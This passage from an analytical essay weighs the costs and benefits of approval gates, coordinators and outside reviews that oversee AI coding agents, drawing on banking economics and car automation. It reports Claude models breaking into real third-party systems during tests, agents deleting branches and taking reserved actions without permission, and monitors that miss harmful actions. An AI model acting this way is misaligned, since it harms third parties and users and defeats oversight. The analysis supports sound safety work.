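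amount in the command ≤ amount the agent declares ≤ amount the request permits

Suppose the recorded request permits deleting up to 14 branches and the agent declares 14. If the command would delete 20, the software blocks it. If a fact is missing or the agent reports uncertainty, the software holds the action for a person to review. The check can only tighten existing permissions, so a convincing form can't give the agent new ones. Auto mode uses the same principle on a smaller scale when Claude Code itself looks up whether an upload's destination is public.

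In Zhu and Wang's 136 test scenarios, the software always gave the intended result and allowed none of the 96 actions that contradicted the server's facts. The 3-divided-by-*n* rule doesn't apply to this result, because Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves instead of drawing them at random from real work. The tests show that the software follows its specification, but not how often real harmful actions would contradict a recorded fact.

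The guarantee also doesn't cover false facts on the server, malicious code inside a permitted tool, or administrators who collude. The user's recorded request is the hardest fact to get right. If a programmer types "clean up old branches", someone has to turn that into a list of permitted branches before the software can check anything. If an AI system writes the list, it can make the same mistake the gate would have made, as happened with the signed lists in *Signed but Not Safe*. If the programmer writes it, the check works, but the programmer has done much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

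Fixed rules are therefore best at stopping actions that would be wrong under any reading of the request, or that the user can specify exactly. They can't determine what "old" means, whether a colleague still needs a branch, or whether an approval given in the morning still covers a similar command in the afternoon. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were misjudgements about what the user had consented to, and rules help least with those.

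Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify the result. A mathematical proof or formally verified code can go to an agent nobody trusts, because a program can check the result. Open-ended research has no such check, so the person needs either an agent they already trust or expensive human oversight.

### What outside reviewers can see

When neither a seeded test nor a rule is enough, people can ask someone outside the company to examine its evidence. Anthropic uses AI monitors on its own staff's agents and on customers' agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitors that read records afterwards and classifiers that block actions. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which does little to settle whether people should trust Claude.

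In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

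They also had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitors too much and could not have learned this from the report. The finding concerns Anthropic's internal monitoring and is not a test of auto mode, but it shows that even a skilled outside reader can need the withheld evidence to judge a company's monitors.

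Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Readers rely on METR's account that Anthropic used neither right and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

METR had more access for its next review, in November, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible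 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers see how much of the conclusion they have to take on METR's word.

An outside review can also uncover errors before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material requested by METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts it should have covered. They then found a fourth incident in that set.

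Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The new search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This works like a seeded test, but with only four cases, a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by one outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

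The regress continues with outside review, because readers now have to trust METR. But METR doesn't sell the monitors it reviews, and it publishes its reasons and the terms of its access. Its reviews can inform a decision about whether to rely on a company's monitoring, but they cover a past period, so they can't catch a bad command when an agent issues it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Checks will sometimes fail, and then somebody has to answer for the damage. Suppose the coordinator added the word "remote" to the programmer's vague request, the gate approved the resulting command, the sub-agent deleted the branches, and the reporter wrote only that 14 old branches were gone. A colleague lost a week's work as a result. The programmer can blame the coordinator, and the company that supplied the AI systems can blame the vague request. The employer that switched on the gate can point out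 that the gate's maker recommended it.

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as handing over authority and responsibility along with a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. In a chain of AI systems, each system can pass an instruction on without taking responsibility for it. The systems also can't pay compensation or lose their jobs, so any accountability has to rest with people and companies.

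Naming one person as responsible for everything is not enough. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. For AI, it means the number of agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. If a company makes one employee answerable for a hundred agents and gives that employee only an AI reporter's summaries, the employee will be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent.

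It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it could have changed. The programmer could have named the branches. The employer could have denied the agent's account permission to delete them. The gate's maker chose how strict to make the gate and was in the best position to run thousands of seeded tests, so the maker should answer for a miss rate it didn't measure or disclose. Assigning responsibility afterwards requires a record of who added each detail and which facts each check relied on. Zhu and Wang's system keeps such a record for its own checks, storing the reason for each decision and digital fingerprints of the facts behind it, so an investigator can rerun the rules later if those facts are still available.

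Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks. The term suggests a point in the chain where responsibility can't pass to the next system and somebody has to accept it before the work continues. In the example, the natural point is just before the remote branches are deleted. The person who accepts responsibility should see the list of branches and who last worked on each one, because a request for approval without that information would make them liable for a loss they had no means to prevent.

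## At what level of autonomy is an intermediary worth its cost?

An intermediary is most clearly worth its cost at high levels of autonomy, where nobody would otherwise check the agents' actions before they happen. At lower levels, its value depends on how carefully the person reads. In an example with partly invented figures, an approval gate pays for itself when each dangerous action would cost at least about $20 if nobody was reviewing, $24 if the gate replaces someone who approves by habit, and $400 if it joins a careful reviewer. Economists developed the reasoning behind such comparisons for banks.

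### The bank as a monitor

A bank lends its savers' money and checks on the borrowers for them. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, asked when this is cheaper than savers checking on borrowers themselves, given that savers can't see whether the bank does its job. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), explaining the economics prize that Diamond shared that year, called his approach entirely new because earlier researchers had taken the functions of banks as given.

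Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, a simplified version of the theory, states the condition under which a bank is worthwhile:

*K* + *D* ≤ min[*S*, *m* × *K*]

A bank that monitors a borrower for *m* lenders is worth using only if it costs less than both alternatives. The bank costs *K* + *D*, where *K* is the cost of monitoring the borrower once and *D* is the extra cost of delegating that job to somebody who has to be kept honest. Leaving the borrower unmonitored loses the savings from monitoring, *S*, and having every lender monitor separately costs *mK*.

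In Diamond's example, a borrower needs $1 million from 10,000 savers with $100 each, who want an average return of 5 percent. The borrower's project has an 80 percent chance of being worth $1.4 million and is otherwise worth $1 million. Only the borrower learns the outcome, so the borrower could claim a bad result and keep the difference. The savers can protect themselves only by shutting the project down if they don't receive the promised amount, which destroys its whole value. To earn 5 percent on average, they have to demand $1,312,500, which the borrower can pay only if the project goes well. The other 20 percent of the time, they destroy a project worth $1 million, for an average loss of $200,000.

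Someone who has checked the project could accept $1 million after a bad result and leave it running. Checking costs $200 per person, or $2 million if all 10,000 savers do it. A bank could check once for $200, but it could also skip the check or lie about what it collected, so the savers threaten to shut the bank if it doesn't pay them in full. With one loan, using a bank achieves nothing, because the bank fails whenever its borrower does. With two independent loans, the income from a good one can cover the shortfall on a bad one, so the bank fails only in the 4 percent of cases where both go bad.

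| Arrangement | Average cost per $1 million loan |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $200,000 |
| Every saver checks | $2,000,000 |
| A bank with two loans checks | $101,000 |

Only $200 of the bank's cost pays for checking. Another $40,000 comes from the risk that the bank itself fails, and $60,800 is profit that gives the banker a reason to check. Diamond puts the delegation cost at $140,800 because he charges the whole bank's failure risk to one loan, but the bank is the cheapest option either way. The borrower also benefits, paying 18.875 percent interest instead of 31.25 percent.

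An approval gate has a similar structure. Running a second model is cheap, and most of the expense comes from its mistakes and from finding out how far to trust it. But savers notice when a bank fails them because their money doesn't arrive, whereas a gate's users often don't notice when it allows a harmful action. They need seeded tests or outside reviews to find these failures. A bank can also use its own profits to cover a bad loan. A gate's maker would cover losses in a comparable way only if it had to compensate users for the harmful actions its gate allowed.

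Diamond's bank becomes cheaper as it makes more independent loans, because its risk of failure and the profit it needs both shrink towards zero. Diamond cautions that this result is too strong, because real borrowers tend to default at the same time. A gate that serves thousands of agents has the same weakness if one flaw makes it miss the same kind of action from all of them.

### A rule for agents

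The same comparison for an intermediary over AI agents is:

net gain per action = share of dangerous actions × loss from each × (catch rate with the layer − catch rate without it) − running cost − cost of false alarms − harm the layer itself causes

The share of dangerous actions depends on the agent and the work. A gate is of little use when the agent rarely acts dangerously. The loss from each dangerous action includes repairs, lost work and harm to other people.

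Both catch rates include actions caught by anyone who checks, so the first includes whatever the person still notices once the layer is in place. A gate adds only the difference between the two rates, which is small if a person would have caught most of the same actions without it.

Running cost covers computing, delay, setup and testing. A false alarm may cost only a few cents if the agent finds another way, but a night's work is lost if an overnight job stops at midnight and waits for its owner. The last term covers new harm, such as a coordinator that turns a vague request into a wrong instruction, or a gate that leads its owner to give the agent riskier jobs.

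Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The gate costs $100 to run, raises 40 false alarms that cost $2 each, and causes no harm itself. Its total cost is $180, or 1.8 cents per action. It catches 89 percent of dangerous actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's planted-command test. If nobody was reviewing before, the gate stops 8.9 of the ten, so it breaks even if each dangerous action would have cost about $20 ($180 / 8.9).

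| Who reviewed before | Catch rate without the gate | Catch rate with the gate | Break-even loss per dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 89% | $20 |
| A habitual approver, whom the gate replaces | 13.6% | 89% | $24 |
| A careful reviewer, who stays careful | 95% | 99.45% | $404 |

The running cost, the price of a false alarm, the number of dangerous actions and the careful reviewer's catch rate are invented. The 40 false alarms match the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' real actions, and the habitual approver's catch rate is the average for the testers Anthropic hired. The last row assumes that the reviewer and the gate make independent errors, and correlated errors would raise the break-even loss.

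The kind of danger matters at least as much as the choice of reviewer. The April 2026 version of auto mode stopped about 30 percent of the harmful actions and 32 percent of the harmless ones it reviewed on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested. At those rates, the false alarms in the example would cost about $6,400, and the break-even loss with no other reviewer would rise from $20 to about $2,200.

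The rule can also help decide how strict a gate should be. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the quick filter alone caught about ten percentage points more of the real overeager actions than the full gate, but it raised about 850 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40. With the example's figures, the filter would stop one more dangerous action for an extra $1,620 in false alarms. That is worth it for somebody who stands to lose $5,000 each time, provided they keep reading the prompts, but not for somebody whose typical loss is $200.

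The rule is based on averages, but if a single mistake could ruin a company, the company has good reason to pay more for protection than the average loss justifies.

### When a person already approves each step

At low autonomy, the person already sees every step, so a gate adds cost but little safety. For example, a programmer who picks out each old branch and has the agent draft the command knows exactly which branches should be deleted. Most of auto mode's mistakes are in judging what the user agreed to, and here the user makes that decision directly.

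But people who click "yes" out of habit can give an agent nearly as much freedom as people who turn the prompts off. For them, the break-even loss is $24, close to the $20 for no review. The difference between the two positions is therefore mainly about how carefully people read the prompts, which a company can measure with seeded tests.

The comparison so far also leaves out the cost of the person's time, although saving time is one of the main reasons people install a gate. Suppose careful review takes ten seconds per action and an hour of the reviewer's time costs $60. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would then take about 28 hours and cost about $1,670.

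| Arrangement | Cost of reviewing | Dangerous actions that get through | Cheapest overall if each of these costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 10 | less than $20 |
| Gate alone | $180 | 1.1 | $20 to $1,600 |
| Careful reviewer alone | $1,670 | 0.5 | never |
| Careful reviewer and gate | $1,850 | 0.055 | more than $1,600 |

The careful reviewer alone is never the cheapest choice. When losses are small, careful reading costs more than it saves, and when they are large, adding the gate costs little. This depends on the reviewer staying careful. If the reviewer's attention fell as far as the 1993 flight experiment suggests it might, the best choice for losses above about $2,500 would be the reviewer without the gate.

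### An intermediary for partly automated cars

The European Union's MEDIATOR project, which ran from 2019 to 2023, tested an intermediary at several levels of autonomy. Its system was meant to decide whether the driver or the car's automation was fitter to drive. Christoph, Cleij and colleagues (2019) found in *Mediating between human driver and automation* that researchers had studied such systems in aviation and the military for several decades, but that the idea was fairly new for cars.

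Car engineers use their own scale of automation, published by the standards body SAE. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road constantly. At level 3, the car is responsible under certain conditions, and the driver can do other things but has to take over on request. MEDIATOR's categories also depended on how much notice the driver got. A driver on "standby" has seconds to take over, while one in "time to sleep" has minutes.

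The system had four parts, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a summary in the EU's research database. The first monitored the driver for fatigue, distraction and discomfort. It also measured how long an unfit driver would need before they could drive safely again, according to Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2021). The second estimated how well the automation could cope now and in the near future. The third, the decision logic, used both assessments to recommend a change of control, trigger an action such as an alert, or enforce an emergency action. The fourth, the interface, showed the driver a "time budget", the time left until the next change.

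The decision is harder than comparing two scores, because a switch takes time and either party's condition may change in the meantime. In *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, Bakos modelled a simple version of this decision as a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when each one affects the odds of what happens next. The simulated car could lose sensors or leave the conditions its automation was designed for.

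MEDIATOR used a computer simulation to examine how accurate its system's decisions were. CORDIS's *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads* lists this simulation separately from the studies with drivers. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports three road studies. In the car used for the first two, the researchers had mostly scripted the high-level decisions in advance, and a professional driver in the right-hand seat did all the driving while the participant sat at dummy controls on the left. These studies therefore show how people respond to such an intermediary, but provide little evidence of whether it chooses correctly between the human and the automation.

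In the first road study, 16 people in Italy tried the interface and rated it well, which helped the researchers choose a design for the second study. In the second, 50 people in Sweden compared the full interface with a simpler one with basic icons and sounds. The full interface reduced both the total time they were distracted and their longest unbroken period of distraction. It made no difference to how fatigue developed, although its alerts seemed to relieve some of the fatigue caused by the task itself. The alerts did not reduce sleepiness.

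The third study used a car with real level 2 automation and live decision logic. Seven professional drivers each drove a one-hour route ten times over several weeks. The system was reliable overall, but its distraction warning was too sensitive. Some drivers thought a system like this would be more useful at level 3 and above. Fiorentino and colleagues call the study exploratory because it had so few drivers.

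Level 2 is awkward for an intermediary because the driver has less to do than an ordinary driver but still has to pay attention all the time. Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR project* notes that the lighter workload may encourage drivers to do other things. *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, by Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, reports an attempt to keep such drivers alert with a spoken and on-screen trivia game. Drivers who played stayed more aware of the road than those who didn't, but there was no difference in fatigue. Hazard warnings helped both groups, and the benefits were still there a week later.

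The automation had taken over so much of the driving that the intermediary had to give the driver something else to do. At level 2, much of the intermediary's work is therefore to keep the driver alert enough to do a dull job. At level 3, it can tell drivers how long they are free and when they will have to take over again. Participants in another simulator study preferred the level 3 mode to level 2, and thought a traffic jam was a good time for the car to take over completely.

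They also liked the system as a whole. On average they rated their trust in it at 5.5 out of 7, and 86 percent expected it to make roads safer. Nobody compared these ratings with how often the system was right, so we can't tell whether their trust was calibrated.

The project's estimates of the system's safety benefit are also uncertain. CORDIS reports that the system could reduce distraction by up to 40 percent, and cites an estimate that distraction plays a role in 5 to 25 percent of European crashes. If those crashes fell in proportion, the system would prevent at most 2 to 10 percent of all crashes. The project also calculated that the system could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside German towns in 2019, but this assumes the system is 50 percent effective, which the driver studies did not measure.

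The system suggested switching to a higher level of automation when one was available, and participants strongly agreed that they would use automation more if their own car did this. Fiorentino and colleagues point out that greater use would improve safety if the automation is safer than the driver. If it isn't, the intermediary would increase risk, and that added risk would belong in the last term of the rule.

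*MILD*, a newer system for level 2 cars, limits that kind of harm by having less control over the car. It can suggest a driving mode or following distance, warn the driver, or adjust the air conditioning, but it sends no direct steering or braking commands. This restriction is intended to avoid new safety and liability problems (*MILD*, 2026).

Unlike a car in the fast lane, a coding agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, so handing a decision back to the programmer is much safer than handing a moving car back to a distracted driver. A time budget might still be useful. If a coordinator could tell the programmer that the agents would need a decision in about twenty minutes, the programmer could do something else until then instead of half-watching the screen.

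### Stakes, reversibility and the number of agents

The loss from an agent's mistake depends on how easily it can be undone. If the agent deletes a local branch that the programmer can restore in ten minutes, the loss at $60 an hour is $10, which is less than the $20 at which the gate breaks even. If the agent deletes a remote branch and a colleague loses a 40-hour week of work, the loss is $2,400, and even a careful reviewer should want the gate.

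Most agents make both cheap and expensive mistakes, and the rule assumes that the gate is equally good at catching either kind. Suppose nine of the ten dangerous actions cost $10 each and the tenth costs $2,400. The average is $249, which makes the gate appear well worth its cost. But a gate that stopped the nine cheap deletions and missed the expensive one would save only $90, half of what it cost, despite a catch rate of 90 percent. Anyone who tests a gate should check the assumption by recording the losses as well as the number of misses.

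Tomašev and colleagues would vary the controls in the same way. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could have standing permissions. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only to what the task requires and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. If a reversible step fails, the system can automatically assign it to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible and critical task should stop the work or go to a person.

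Having more agents makes an intermediary more attractive for two reasons. One person can read only so many commands, so without an intermediary the catch rate falls as agents are added. Fixed costs are also spread over more actions. Suppose testing the gate in the example costs $10,000. If only one team with 10,000 actions uses the results, the break-even loss with no other reviewer rises from $20 to about $1,140. If a thousand such teams share the cost, it rises to only about $21. Diamond's bank saves money in the same way, by replacing 10,000 checks with one. This saving is a good reason for the maker of a gate to do the testing and publish the results. It shrinks if the teams' work differs so much that they need separate tests.

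### When something else is the better purchase

A sandbox is often a better first safeguard than a gate, because it limits damage without requiring a judgment about what the user meant. It suits work that an agent can finish without affecting anything outside the sandbox, such as rewriting and testing code. It can't help when the agent has to send an email or release an update to customers.

Adding a sandbox first can also make the gate cheaper. In OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and only 720 went to the reviewer. If the costs in the earlier example fell in proportion, the gate would cost about $13 instead of $180. Suppose the sandbox also made nine of the ten dangerous actions harmless. The gate would then have only one left to catch, but its break-even loss per dangerous action would be about $15, slightly less than before. If the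 gate still had to review all 10,000 actions, the break-even loss would be about $200.

The calculation is different for coordinators, since people mainly use them to get more work done. In Xu and colleagues' tests, systems with a coordinator completed about 11 percentage points more tasks than a single agent, but they also took reserved actions in about 11 percentage points more tasks, or roughly one extra violation for each extra task completed. A coordinator is worth using only if the benefit of a finished task outweighs the harm of a violation, which seems unlikely when the violation is faxing a patient's referral letter without permission.

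A single agent may be the better choice even when delegation would go smoothly. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "delegation overhead" for the extra work of negotiating a task, agreeing its terms, checking the result and doing the coordinator's own reasoning. Switching to another agent halfway through adds more. Because of this overhead, tasks below a certain level of complexity, which they call the "complexity floor", are better done directly. A coordinator that writes a brief for a sub-agent to correct one spelling mistake, then checks the correction, has probably done more work than correcting it directly would have taken.

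An intermediary isn't worth its cost for tasks that are short, predictable and of little consequence. A task must meet all three conditions, because deleting a customer database is also quick and simple but has serious consequences. A programmer can skip the coordinator for any small job, but should skip the approval gate only if a mistake would do little harm.

Overhead also grows with the length of the delegation chain. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A often can't observe C directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, and that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. Longer chains need more of these certificates, and each one adds to *D* in Diamond's condition.

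At very high stakes, an intermediary can be well worth its cost even when the agent it supervises is not. If each dangerous action in the example cost $100,000, the gate would prevent $890,000 in losses at a cost of $180. The actions it missed would still cost $110,000 on average, so the agent would have to earn at least $11 per action to be worth running. Tomašev and colleagues note that the overhead of monitoring and assurance can make a human cheaper for such tasks. Often only one step is that dangerous, so the agent can still do the others. It can find the old branches and list who last worked on each, and the programmer can then delete them by hand.
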